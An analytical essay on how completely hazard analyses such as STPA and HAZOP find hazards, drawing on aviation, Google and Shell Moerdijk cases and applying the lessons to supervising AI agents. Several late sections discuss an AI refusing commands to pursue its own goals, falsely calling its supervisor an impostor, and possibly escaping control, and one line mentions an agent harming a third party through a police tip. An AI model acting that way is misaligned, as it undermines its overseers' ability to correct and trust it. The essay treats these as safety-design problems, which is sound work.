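How well a hazard analysis works depends on the share of a system's hazards that it finds and the share of its findings that are real. Engineers can work out how many findings are real by investigating each one, but to work out the share of hazards found, they would need a complete list of the hazards, which nobody has.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. They can plant flaws in a design and see how many the analysts find, although people tend to plant flaws that are easy to imagine. They can also compare an analysis with later accidents or with another team's results. Accidents are the most convincing test, but they reveal only hazards whose harm somebody has noticed and explained. Harm from an AI agent's side effects may go unnoticed or be blamed on something else. If the finance department blamed its failed restore job on a faulty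 disk, nobody would learn from the failure that the analysis had overlooked the job.

### A blind comparison at a fertiliser plant

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the standard method in the chemical industry, a team considers how each part of a plant could deviate from its intended operation, for example "no flow" in a pipe. In 2022, Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas compared HAZOP with STPA on a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system. Their abstract, published by MIT, describes a blind study by independent expert teams, and Leveson gives the details.

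| | HAZOP team | STPA team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it worked | Before the plant started up | After an accident, without knowing about it |
| Experience | Over a decade with HAZOP | Over a decade with STPA |
| Knowledge of the plant | Many specialists who knew the detailed design | Less, but it could ask questions that came up in the analysis |
| Size and time | More than twice the STPA team's | Less than half the HAZOP team's |
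| Result | 436 actions, none of which dealt with the flaw | The causes of the accident and the corrective actions |

The flaw contributed to a hydrogen fire. The methanator is a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane. When it shut down automatically, a valve should have cut off the supply of seal gas, but the design did not require this. In STPA's terms, the automation failed to provide a control action in a context where it was needed.

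Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. According to Leveson, the HAZOP did not adequately consider missing feedback, untested assumptions about operators, or conflicting commands, such as an automatic shutdown while an operator is opening a valve. The list of 436 actions also shows that a long list can omit an important hazard.

If "time" means how long each team worked, STPA took less than a quarter of the person-hours. The result is impressive, but it comes from one system and one known accident. A method that finds half of such flaws would pass a one-flaw test half the time. Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

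The choice of case also favours STPA. The plant had already had an accident caused by a flaw that its HAZOP had missed, so HAZOP could not do better than STPA on that flaw. A balanced comparison would also include plants where an STPA was done first and something later went wrong. Leveson lists what the HAZOP overlooked but gives no such list for STPA.

### Flaws in certified aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a broader evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The project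 then compared their findings with in-service incidents that the specialists had not known about.

vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, describe an analysis of software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. This can keep an aircraft on the runway when the pilots abandon a take-off, but the same command is dangerous in flight. They report three catastrophic flaws that could make software shut down both engines:

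- Two failures combine and have a counter-intuitive effect.
- A single failure affects several software systems in a complex way.
- Three systems interact without any failure, when someone moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

Software of this kind had shut down both engines in incidents in 2016 and 2018. The first caused only delays. In the second, the aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not locate the problem, since no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both incidents exactly matched the STPA findings.

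This is good evidence that newcomers to STPA can find serious flaws that experts using other methods have missed, at least with training from the method's developers. It is weaker evidence of how many they miss. Both incidents involved the same kind of software, so they are closer to one test than two. vanHoudt and Thomas do not say how many scenarios the teams produced, and a longer list is more likely to contain a match.

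All the participants, who were experienced regulators, thought that STPA would produce important insights beyond those of current processes. When asked whether it would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. These percentages would fit a group of 16 people. A survey of opinions cannot measure which hazards STPA misses.

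Thomas reached similar conclusions with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2021. According to the summary on MIT's site, the commission's staff used STPA to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

Much of the relevant evidence may never become public. Participants in the FAA project said that companies have little or no incentive to tell regulators about safety concerns that new methods reveal. Companies have even less reason to publicise an analysis that missed a hazard.

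### Google's trials on its own services

Google first used STPA in 2020. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes applying it to the system that shows road closures on Google Maps. Outside organisations send lists of closed roads. The system compares each new list with the previous one and sends the map commands to add or remove the closures that have changed.

Suppose 25th Street appears on the second list, but the command to close it never takes effect on the map. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the system finds no change and never resends the command. Drivers continue to see an open road. Every component works as designed, but the system's process model assumes the map matches the last list, and the system gets no feedback from the map to correct that assumption. The analysts' revised control structure adds that feedback.

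Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) report in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* that the analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved. They estimate that finding the flaws later would have taken weeks or months. They also say that the analysis prevented a major outage for all users in a region, though nobody can check how bad that outage would have been.

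Thomas and colleagues also report that STPA has several times identified the flaws behind a major outage weeks before it occurred. These cases are better evidence because they are predictions, although the flaws were not fixed in time. Thomas and colleagues do not say how many outages the analyses failed to predict.

Google engineers wrote in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that some of the company's most complex systems required "engineer-weeks of work per analysis." They found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. Their main example is a 2021 outage caused by a program that automatically reduces a service's computing quota if the service is not using all of it. Incorrect usage data led the program to plan a large cut for a critical service. The system delayed the cut for several weeks as a precaution but sent no warning about it.

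The engineers say that the faulty usage data "quickly jumped out" when they analysed this program. This shows that STPA can describe the outage, but it is weak evidence that STPA could have predicted it, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. As they analysed more systems, they found that feedback was often less well understood than control. This more general finding may be more useful to people who supervise AI agents.

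Google could run a better test than any of these, because it investigates outages in many services it has already analysed. For each outage, engineers could check whether the earlier analysis had listed the cause. The proportion listed would estimate the share of hazards the analysis finds, at least among hazards that cause outages. Engineers could also record how many listed scenarios turned out to be impossible, since investigating false alarms takes time.

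### Other methods and less experienced teams

Comparisons with other methods often use measures other than the number of hazards found or missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, a method for working out what happens if each function of a system fails, and concludes that STPA is the better choice. It compares how the methods work, how they handle interactions between systems and what requirements they produce, so it does not give a rate of missed hazards.

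Raw counts are especially misleading because each method counts different things. A failure mode and effects analysis counts component failures, a HAZOP may count recommended actions, and STPA counts unsafe control actions or loss scenarios. One missing requirement could appear once in one analysis and a dozen times in another. It would be fairer to count the distinct design changes each method leads to and have independent engineers judge which are necessary.

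Such a count would still leave out some strengths of the older methods. A failure mode and effects analysis gives maintenance staff a record for each part, and a fault tree can be used to calculate probabilities when failures are random and independent. An organisation that uses an AI agent to control physical equipment may need these methods as well as STPA.

Leveson considers very few published comparisons scientific. She writes that in many of them, experts carried out the HAZOP while beginners carried out the STPA and did it poorly, often on very simple systems. This is a fair objection to judging STPA at its best by those comparisons. But a company that adopts STPA for its AI agents will probably start with beginners, so the beginners' results are relevant to what it can expect.

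Little of this evidence shows how much STPA's results vary between teams. Klein and colleagues tell software engineers that they can learn the method "with some support", but not in a 90-minute session. Each participant in the FAA project completed an individual analysis, but the presentation by vanHoudt and Thomas gives only the combined findings, so it doesn't show how many people found each flaw on their own. Those counts would help predict what another team would find, because a flaw found by 15 out of 16 people is much more likely to be found again than one found by a single person.

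### Estimating what two teams both missed

If two teams analyse the same system separately, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked animals in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 40 scenarios, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B has found 20 of team A's 40, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 scenarios are half of the total:

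total ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different scenarios, so about 10 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is realistic for hazards. Suppose a system has 40 obvious hazards and 60 obscure ones, and each team independently finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 32 + 6 = 38 hazards. On average the lists share about 26, since

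0.8 × 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 60 = 26.2

The estimated total is 38 × 38 / 26.2, or about 55, which implies that the teams missed about five hazards, but they actually missed about 50. Both teams found mostly the obvious hazards, so their lists overlapped heavily and looked nearly complete.

A blind spot that both teams share has no effect on the estimate. If neither team asks the finance department about the file store, the restore job is on neither list, and the calculation can't detect it.

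The estimate can also be too high if the teams look in different places. In the wargame with surveillance drones, for example, the defenders had anticipated just under half of the attackers' attacks, but they had probably anticipated a larger share of all possible attacks, because the attackers were looking for gaps.

Someone also has to decide when two differently worded scenarios are the same. If the analysts in the first example recognised only 10 of the 20 shared scenarios, their estimate would double from 60 to 120. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the July 2026 study that applies STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis, an early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers. The researchers switched to comparing the words in each entry, but comparing meanings produced match rates 43 to 61 percentage points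 higher. They treat the higher rates as an upper bound.

If the teams' scenarios overlap little, and someone has matched them carefully, that is a sign that many may remain unfound. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because the teams may have found nearly everything or may think alike.

### Language models as analysts

Language models make it easy to add more analysts. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT for STPA. They found it too unreliable to work alone but thought it could outperform human experts if people guided it carefully. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses a model to fill in parts of an analysis and track how they connect.

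The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses a model to propose losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates an entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping tedious combinations, but if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no entries for that controller.

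The number of unsafe control actions found depended heavily on the model. Across a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, the five models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 per system. When the researchers repeated the analyses with four of the models, each model's total usually changed little. Running one model several times therefore reveals little about what it leaves out, and the consistent totals could give analysts false confidence.

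The researchers also had four models use the tool to analyse the tool itself. They searched the results for keywords indicating 29 principles they had written for such tools. Twenty-one of the principles concern the quality of the analysis, and eight concern its management, such as logging every call to a model.

| Model | Quality principles found (of 21) | Management principles found (of 8) | Unsafe control actions |
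| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 3 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 1 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 8 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 248 |
| All four combined | 17 | 8 | Not calculated |

The last row shows how little the other models added. Claude Sonnet 4 found 17 quality principles on its own, and so did all four models together, which means that every principle the others found was already on its list. If the models' omissions had been independent, the expected number of quality principles that all four missed would have been

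21 × (12/21) × (9/21) × (6/21) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3

They actually missed four. A capture-recapture estimate from the two most thorough models would also be wrong. All 15 of Gemini's principles were among Claude's 17, so the estimated total would be 15 × 17 / 15 = 17, which would imply that no principles were left to find.

The example shows that lists from three companies' models can agree and still be incomplete by the test's own standard. It does not prove that the models missed four real hazards. The keyword search could miss a principle stated in different words, and some principles may suit instructions for a tool better than an analysis of its hazards. The researchers also wrote the principles themselves, and no safety engineers independently assessed the results.

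More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together found 18 of the quality principles and all eight management principles, while the two GPT-4o models together found 12 quality principles and three management principles. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations and missing types of unsafe action. On these requests, adding the 21 quality principles to the model's instructions raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. However, when the GPT-4o pair analysed the tool, the full set of instructions reduced the average number of unsafe control actions it listed from 143 to 97. Only an expert review could show whether the shorter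 analysis was better focused or had left out real hazards.

### Whether the analyst shares the agent's blind spots

A model can analyse only the system that someone describes to it. The researchers gave the GPT-4o pair three descriptions of the tool. The models found all eight management principles from the 490-word description, four from the 66-word one and three from the original, which had 227 words. The shortest description did not mention the part of the tool that compares different models' answers, and the models missed the principle about that part. The longest description also produced the longest analysis, with 80 unsafe control actions, compared with 60 from the shortest and 48 from the original, so the keyword search had more chances to find a match.

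Capable models can fill some gaps from general knowledge. The stronger pair also analysed a code-review assistant and derived requirements for audit logs, fixed model versions and attacks hidden in the input, though the assistant's description mentioned none of these. For the file-cleaning agent, a capable model might similarly suggest that some scheduled jobs use folders only occasionally. It could not determine that the finance department has such a job, or which folders the job reads, unless someone provided that information or access to it.

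Using the same model as both agent and analyst creates different problems depending on why the agent overlooked the harm:

- The agent lacked a fact, such as the existence of the restore job. Any analyst with the same documents lacks it too, including a person or a different model.
- The agent had the relevant knowledge but did not use it, as may have happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip. As an analyst, the same model might identify the detective if someone asked it who receives the agent's submissions.
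- The model does not regard the outcome as harmful. It may then omit the outcome both when it acts and when it lists losses, so the analysts need a different source for their losses, such as the people the system affects.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* does not measure how common each of these is, because its models wrote analyses but did not act as agents. Researchers could test this by having several models carry out tasks with hidden side effects and, separately, write hazard analyses for the same tasks. They could then compare what each model overlooked in the two roles. If a model's analyses missed its own side effects more often than an equally capable model's analyses did, companies would have a reason to use different models for the two jobs.

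Changing the model would not supply a missing fact, but a model could draft the questions that analysts put to each department.

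## Whether designers can cover effects the agent cannot represent

Nobody has measured what share of a system's hazards STPA finds, so the case for relying on it rests partly on its logic. Designers can see parts of the system that the agent cannot. They start from losses, so they don't need to predict everything the agent might do. They then write constraints that keep the system out of hazardous states, which protects people even from causes that nobody thought of.

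The argument depends most on these constraints. If every route from normal operation to a loss passes through some set of states H, a control that keeps the system out of H prevents the loss. For example, if the file store never permanently erases a folder, the agent cannot destroy the finance archive by deleting it, even if nobody knows about the restore job. This works only if the loss is on the designers' list, every route to it passes through H, and the control can act in time to keep the system out of H.

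How strong the conclusion is depends on what "cover" means.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete coverage | The designers account for every effect that the agent's model leaves out | A single effect that nobody considered |
| Coverage of named losses | The design blocks every effect that would lead to a loss on the list | A single route to a listed loss that stays open |
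| Added coverage | The design prevents some harm that the agent would have caused on its own | Evidence that the agent would have avoided all of that harm anyway |

Designers cannot cover every effect of an agent's actions, and STPA is not meant to. Deleting a folder, for example, slightly warms the disk, shortens the next backup and changes where other programs' files are stored, but almost none of this matters to anyone. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent so that they can ignore such effects.

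### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Designers also work from models, and at Shell's Moerdijk plant they shared the operators' mistaken belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The official investigation report is the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

The belief came from a 1977 laboratory test in which Shell heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used and saw no reaction. Its engineers later treated ethylbenzene as inert under all conditions. But the test was for a reactor completely full of liquid, while in the newer plant's reactors, liquid trickled over a bed of catalyst pellets. If the pellets do not get wet enough, dry patches form and overheat. Shell had recognised this danger for later stages of operation but not for the warming-up stage.

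The catalyst changed as well. Shell approved one from a new supplier around 2000, and in 2011 the supplier altered its production process. The content of hexavalent chromium, a strongly oxidising form of the metal, rose from 0.1–0.2% by weight to as much as 5%. The supplier did not point this out because the product still met the agreed specification. The safety data sheet listed the new composition, but Shell's staff did not notice it, and in 2014 they assessed the catalyst assuming its properties had not changed.

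Three safety studies had also missed the reaction.

| Study | What it left out |
| --- | --- |
| Design review, 1997 | The warming-up stage, which Shell considered low-risk |
| Safety report, 2000 | An exploding reactor, which was not among its ten accident scenarios for the plant |
| Study of hazardous reactions, 2010–11 | The question of whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst, although the liquid's data sheet warned of reactions with oxidisers |

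In April 2010, a reactor of the same kind ran out of control while warming up at Shell's plant in Nanhai, China. The temperature passed 685°C, while the design limit at Moerdijk was 210°C. The Nanhai operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not look into the operators' suggestion. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson writes that nobody at Shell thought such an event was possible, but she also reports the operators' suspicion. So a few people in the company had the missing variable in their model, but the designers never received it.

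On 3 June 2014, the pressure in a reactor in Moerdijk rose from 7 bar to more than 93 within about two minutes. Temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the reactor exploded. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and two people working nearby suffered bruises and burns.

Any chemical plant's list of losses would include an explosion, and a reactor bursts only when its pressure is too high. The reactor had pressure relief devices, but they could not release gas fast enough. According to the Dutch board, the designers had not provided relief that could contain a runaway reaction because they believed one was impossible. This exposes a weakness in the argument for coverage, because a constraint on pressure applies whatever the cause, but engineers rely on their model of causes to decide how fast a rise the equipment should handle. Similarly, if designers keep deleted folders for 100 days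 because the longest cycle they know of is a quarter, whether they have chosen a long enough period depends on how well they know who uses the folders.

Defenders of STPA can reply that Shell broke the method's rule that analysts should not discard a hazard because they think it unlikely. According to Leveson, Shell's studies left out a reactor explosion for that reason, despite its huge potential impact. If the studies had included it, someone would have had to ask what would limit the pressure if a runaway happened anyway. This reply is only partly convincing, because engineers and managers at the plant considered the explosion "literally unimaginable". A rule against discounting unlikely events does little to make analysts include events they think are impossible, and every analysis has to leave those out.

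Involving people who do not share the designers' assumptions is more promising. *Boom what happened*, from the Dutch engineering institute KIVI, summarises a talk on the accident by Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell. One lesson was that design teams must let outsiders help review their work, including their programme of experiments. The reaction would not have been hard to find. The Dutch board cites a standard handbook that describes various hydrocarbons reacting with a chromium compound in the catalyst, and the board concludes that a basic test after a process change would have revealed the danger.

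Even designers who are looking for a particular harm can miss it. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a machine-learning model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs and the cost measure concealed the bias.

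These cases show that designers cannot take coverage of named losses for granted. The designers' analysis also adds no protection where it has the same gap as the operators' understanding, as it did for the reaction at Moerdijk.

### An agent with no fixed task

The file-cleaning agent has one job and two control actions, but a general-purpose agent might book travel, repair a database, and install or write new tools as it works. Analysts cannot list its tasks in advance, and it is unclear where they should draw the system boundary. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a system can easily do more than people assume it might, and this is more likely when an agent can run any command.

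The analysts can start from what the agent is able to change. Suppose an agent has 30 tools and a typical task takes five tool calls, which allows 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible sequences. Perhaps only six of the tools affect anything outside the agent's own workspace, by deleting, overwriting, sending, paying, publishing or granting access. The table of unsafe control actions pairs each of these six tools with the four types of unsafe control action, so it has 24 combinations however long the sequences are. The losses a company wants to avoid also change less than its agent's tasks, because it will want to keep its money, its accounts and its customers' secrets whatever the agent is doing.

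However, the 24 combinations do not include the contexts that make an action unsafe, which vary even more for a general agent. A program can check whether a payment exceeds a limit, but not whether the company should be paying that supplier. Constraints that work for every task therefore tend to be blunt, such as spending caps, a ban on permanent deletion or required approval for messages to outsiders. The listed losses can still happen in many ways, so these constraints do not achieve coverage of named losses. They can still stop some harm that the agent would not have recognised, which is enough for added coverage.

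Analysts may sometimes find no workable set of constraints, but the analysis can still be useful. Barrett and colleagues suggest that modelling an AI that may be impossible to control could still be worthwhile if it helps designers understand that they should not build it. A company might similarly conclude that it cannot safely give a general agent unrestricted access to its bank accounts.

### People left out of the analysis

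The list of losses in an STPA depends on whom the analysts count as stakeholders. If they leave out the people an agent harms, later steps are unlikely to correct the omission.

Other harms have no single source. Suppose a small public archive has a website that can handle 100 requests per second, and 5,000 companies each run an agent that checks it every ten seconds. Each agent is harmless on its own, but together they make 500 requests per second, and the site goes down. A designer who analyzed only one company's agent would probably find nothing wrong.

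Analysts can address this by drawing a larger boundary. STAMP allows control structures that include regulators, and Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk extends to the Dutch government and the European Union. In the archive example, the site's owner could limit how many requests each visitor makes, or the companies could agree on a shared limit. But a larger boundary helps only if someone at the higher level has the authority to act and the information to see the problem. At Moerdijk, inspectors mostly rated Shell's safety management system as reasonable or good. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid did not think inspectors with little time and money could be expected to find deeper flaws that Shell had missed.

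Analysts can look for missing losses by asking more people. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* reports an example involving Avola, a program that applies the rules on welfare benefits and helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible. The eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. The researchers used the participants' maps of the system in an STPA. The participants helped them identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed on its own, including people being denied benefits and being unable to contest wrongful decisions. Appeals are a form of feedback in control terms, so if people cannot appeal, the city may never learn that a decision was wrong.

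This is useful evidence, but the comparison was with a public register, and safety experts working alone might also have thought of appeals. The study also focused on people who represent the public's interests rather than on welfare applicants themselves. The researchers reasonably argue that people who have been harmed often need expert help to make their case, but an ombudsman is less likely to hear from people who never complain.

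Involving more people can also produce disagreement. Barrett and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking and meet a few basic fairness conditions. They suggest that it may therefore be impossible to combine people's preferences fairly into one coherent set of safety constraints. The theorem is less of an obstacle to choosing losses, since analysts can list every loss that anyone names without ranking them. But they need a ranking when constraints conflict. For example, if keeping everyone's folders leaves no room for new data, someone has to decide whose loss matters more.

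### Changes after the analysis

Within months of a company finishing its hazard analysis, its agent may have new tools and new people relying on its work. The company at Moerdijk had a formal procedure for managing changes, but it missed a change in its catalyst because the product still met its specification and nobody saw a reason to test it again. Similarly, an AI provider could update a model without changing its name or interface. The company's software would still run, but its hazard analysis would describe the old model.

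Evidence from one setting may also not hold in another. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough to show it was safe on the 737 MAX. The two versions had important differences, which Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

A long period without accidents can make the problem worse. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations relaxing safety rules because nothing has gone wrong, when they may just have been lucky. An agent with a 5% chance of causing a serious incident each month would still have about a 54% chance of going a year without one. Shell had reassuring evidence of this kind. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report* notes that staff had flushed the reactor with warm ethylbenzene many times before. The plant's main safety indicator, the number of large leaks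 per 100 employees, had also fallen from 4.9 in 2011 to 2.7 in 2013.

The main remedy is to monitor the assumptions behind a design. Leveson suggests that Shell could have used an indicator that checked for changes in the catalyst. Someone would have had to record that safety depended on the catalyst's composition, and people tend not to write down assumptions they have stopped noticing.

Constraints on states also stay valid longer than lists of causes. A ban on permanent deletion is right for any model, just as a limit on reactor pressure is right for any catalyst. But the means of enforcing a constraint may go out of date. For example, a new tool might let the agent reach the disks without going through the file store. After each change, engineers can check whether every route to the hazardous state still passes through the control, which is a narrower task than predicting everything the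 new agent might do.

### An agent with a better model than its designers

A capable agent with broad access might find the restore job, the auditors' schedule and the backup settings, while its designers have forgotten all three. The designers' model would then be the one with the gaps, and their constraints could cause harm, as in Barrett and colleagues' example of an intelligence agency that forces a better-informed agent to flag too many messages.

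But a good model does not make an agent safe. Barrett and colleagues give four reasons why an AI might not carry out a command:

- It understands the system's intended objectives better than its controller does.
- It pursues only some of those objectives.
- It gives them different priorities.
- It has other goals.

They also suggest that an AI pursuing its own goals could claim that the person giving the command is an impostor. A supervisor may be unable to tell these cases apart, because in each one the AI does not comply and offers a plausible explanation. The formal argument about absent variables then applies to the supervisor. If justified and unjustified refusals look identical, no rule for when to overrule the agent and when to defer to it will always be right. Another option, such as pausing the agent while someone checks its explanation, is often acceptable in every case, but not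 when delay is itself dangerous, as it would be if the agency might miss a bomb plot.

Designers can benefit from a better-informed agent by allowing it to add restrictions but not remove them. If the agent predicts that a permitted action would hurt someone, it can decline to act and explain why. If it considers a prohibited action harmless, the prohibition stays until a person has checked. The system avoids harmful actions that either the agent or its designers foresee, provided the agent uses what it knows. However, the system loses some useful actions that only the agent could tell were safe, and this rule does not prevent harm caused by failing to act.

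Barrett and colleagues find some encouragement in human organisations. A chief executive can control a company whose thousands of employees are together far more capable than the executive, and analysts have applied STPA to hierarchies like this. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI may differ in its speed, in how hard it pushes towards a target and in how widely it can deceive. *Unsafe at any AUC* offers little help here, because it rejects discussion of hypothetical future AI when this distracts from risks in real systems. But even an agent that is not superhuman may have a better model than its designers in some respect, for example because it has access to a server that they have not looked at for years.

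Despite this objection, the designers' constraints add coverage unless the agent already avoids every harm they prevent. That is unlikely as long as designers can ask people whom the agent cannot reach and agents sometimes fail to use information they have.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, a general result from control theory, seems to favour the capable agent. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set it out in the 1950s. It states that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require.

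Suppose there are D possible disturbances and the regulator has R responses. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to a particular outcome, so R responses and O outcomes can account for at most R × O disturbances. Therefore

O ≥ D / R

With 12 disturbances and three responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four. It needs 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

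This implies that a supervisor who can only approve, refuse or pause cannot steer an agent with thousands of possible actions towards one exact result. A more capable agent increases the variety the supervisor has to deal with, and a second supervisor with the same three options adds no new responses.

A simple control may still make a complex agent safe. The calculation assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response, and many safety controls are useful because this is false. If the store refuses every permanent deletion, the folder survives no matter which one the agent chose or why. One response deals with any number of disturbances because the designers care about only one feature of the outcome, whether the folder survives. A constraint on a hazardous state works the same way.

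Designers can also reduce the number of disturbances by cutting the agent's permissions. An agent that can run 50 commands on each of 1,000 folders has 50,000 possible actions. If it can only move folders to separate storage, it has 1,000, and staff can undo each one by moving the folder back. But Ashby's law applies to the agent too, so it needs many kinds of action to deal with many kinds of request, and a later task may require a permission that designers have removed.

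Having enough responses is also only a minimum requirement. The operator of the file-cleaning agent could withdraw its permission at any time, which was the right response, but had no feedback showing that this was needed.

### Uncertainty about the analysis itself

Bjerga, Aven and Zio criticised STAMP in 2016 for neglecting uncertainty. An analysis can list scenarios and requirements without stating how confident anyone is in the assumptions behind them. The assumption that no job needs a folder for longer than a quarter might come from a survey of every department or from one engineer's guess, and the control structure would look the same either way.

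The Moerdijk accident supports this criticism, but it also shows that adding a probability may not be enough. Shell did consider how likely an explosion was, but its answer depended on the belief that the reaction could not happen. Recording the evidence for that belief would have been more useful. The evidence was a single test from 1977, at temperatures up to 130°C, with a different catalyst and type of reactor. Anyone who read that in 2014 would have had good reason to repeat the test. STPA already asks analysts to write down their assumptions, so they could add the evidence for each one without changing the method.

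*Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether STAMP's tools suit systems that learn from examples. It also states that specific measures can reduce risk but never eliminate it. Barrett and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee that analysts will find every hazard and every pathway to loss of control.

This concession means that designers cannot promise complete coverage. They also cannot guarantee coverage of a named loss if the guarantee depends on having found every route to it. They can still give a guarantee where a control blocks all the routes at once. If a disk physically cannot erase data, no command from the agent will erase it, even if the analysis was incomplete. Such guarantees are narrow, since the agent could still fill the disk or publish its contents.

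Designers' constraints can block harms the agent misses even if the constraints are incomplete, but how many they block depends on how far the designers' gaps overlap with the agent's. Suppose 100 actions would each cause harm. The agent fails to recognise the danger in 20 of them, and the designers' constraints also fail to block 20 of the 100. About four harmful actions get through if the two sets of gaps are unrelated, but all 20 do if the sets are identical, in which case the analysis has added nothing. Designers therefore gain most from consulting people whose information differs from both their own and the agent's, such as the staff who run the restore job or the operators in Nanhai who suspected the ethylbenzene.
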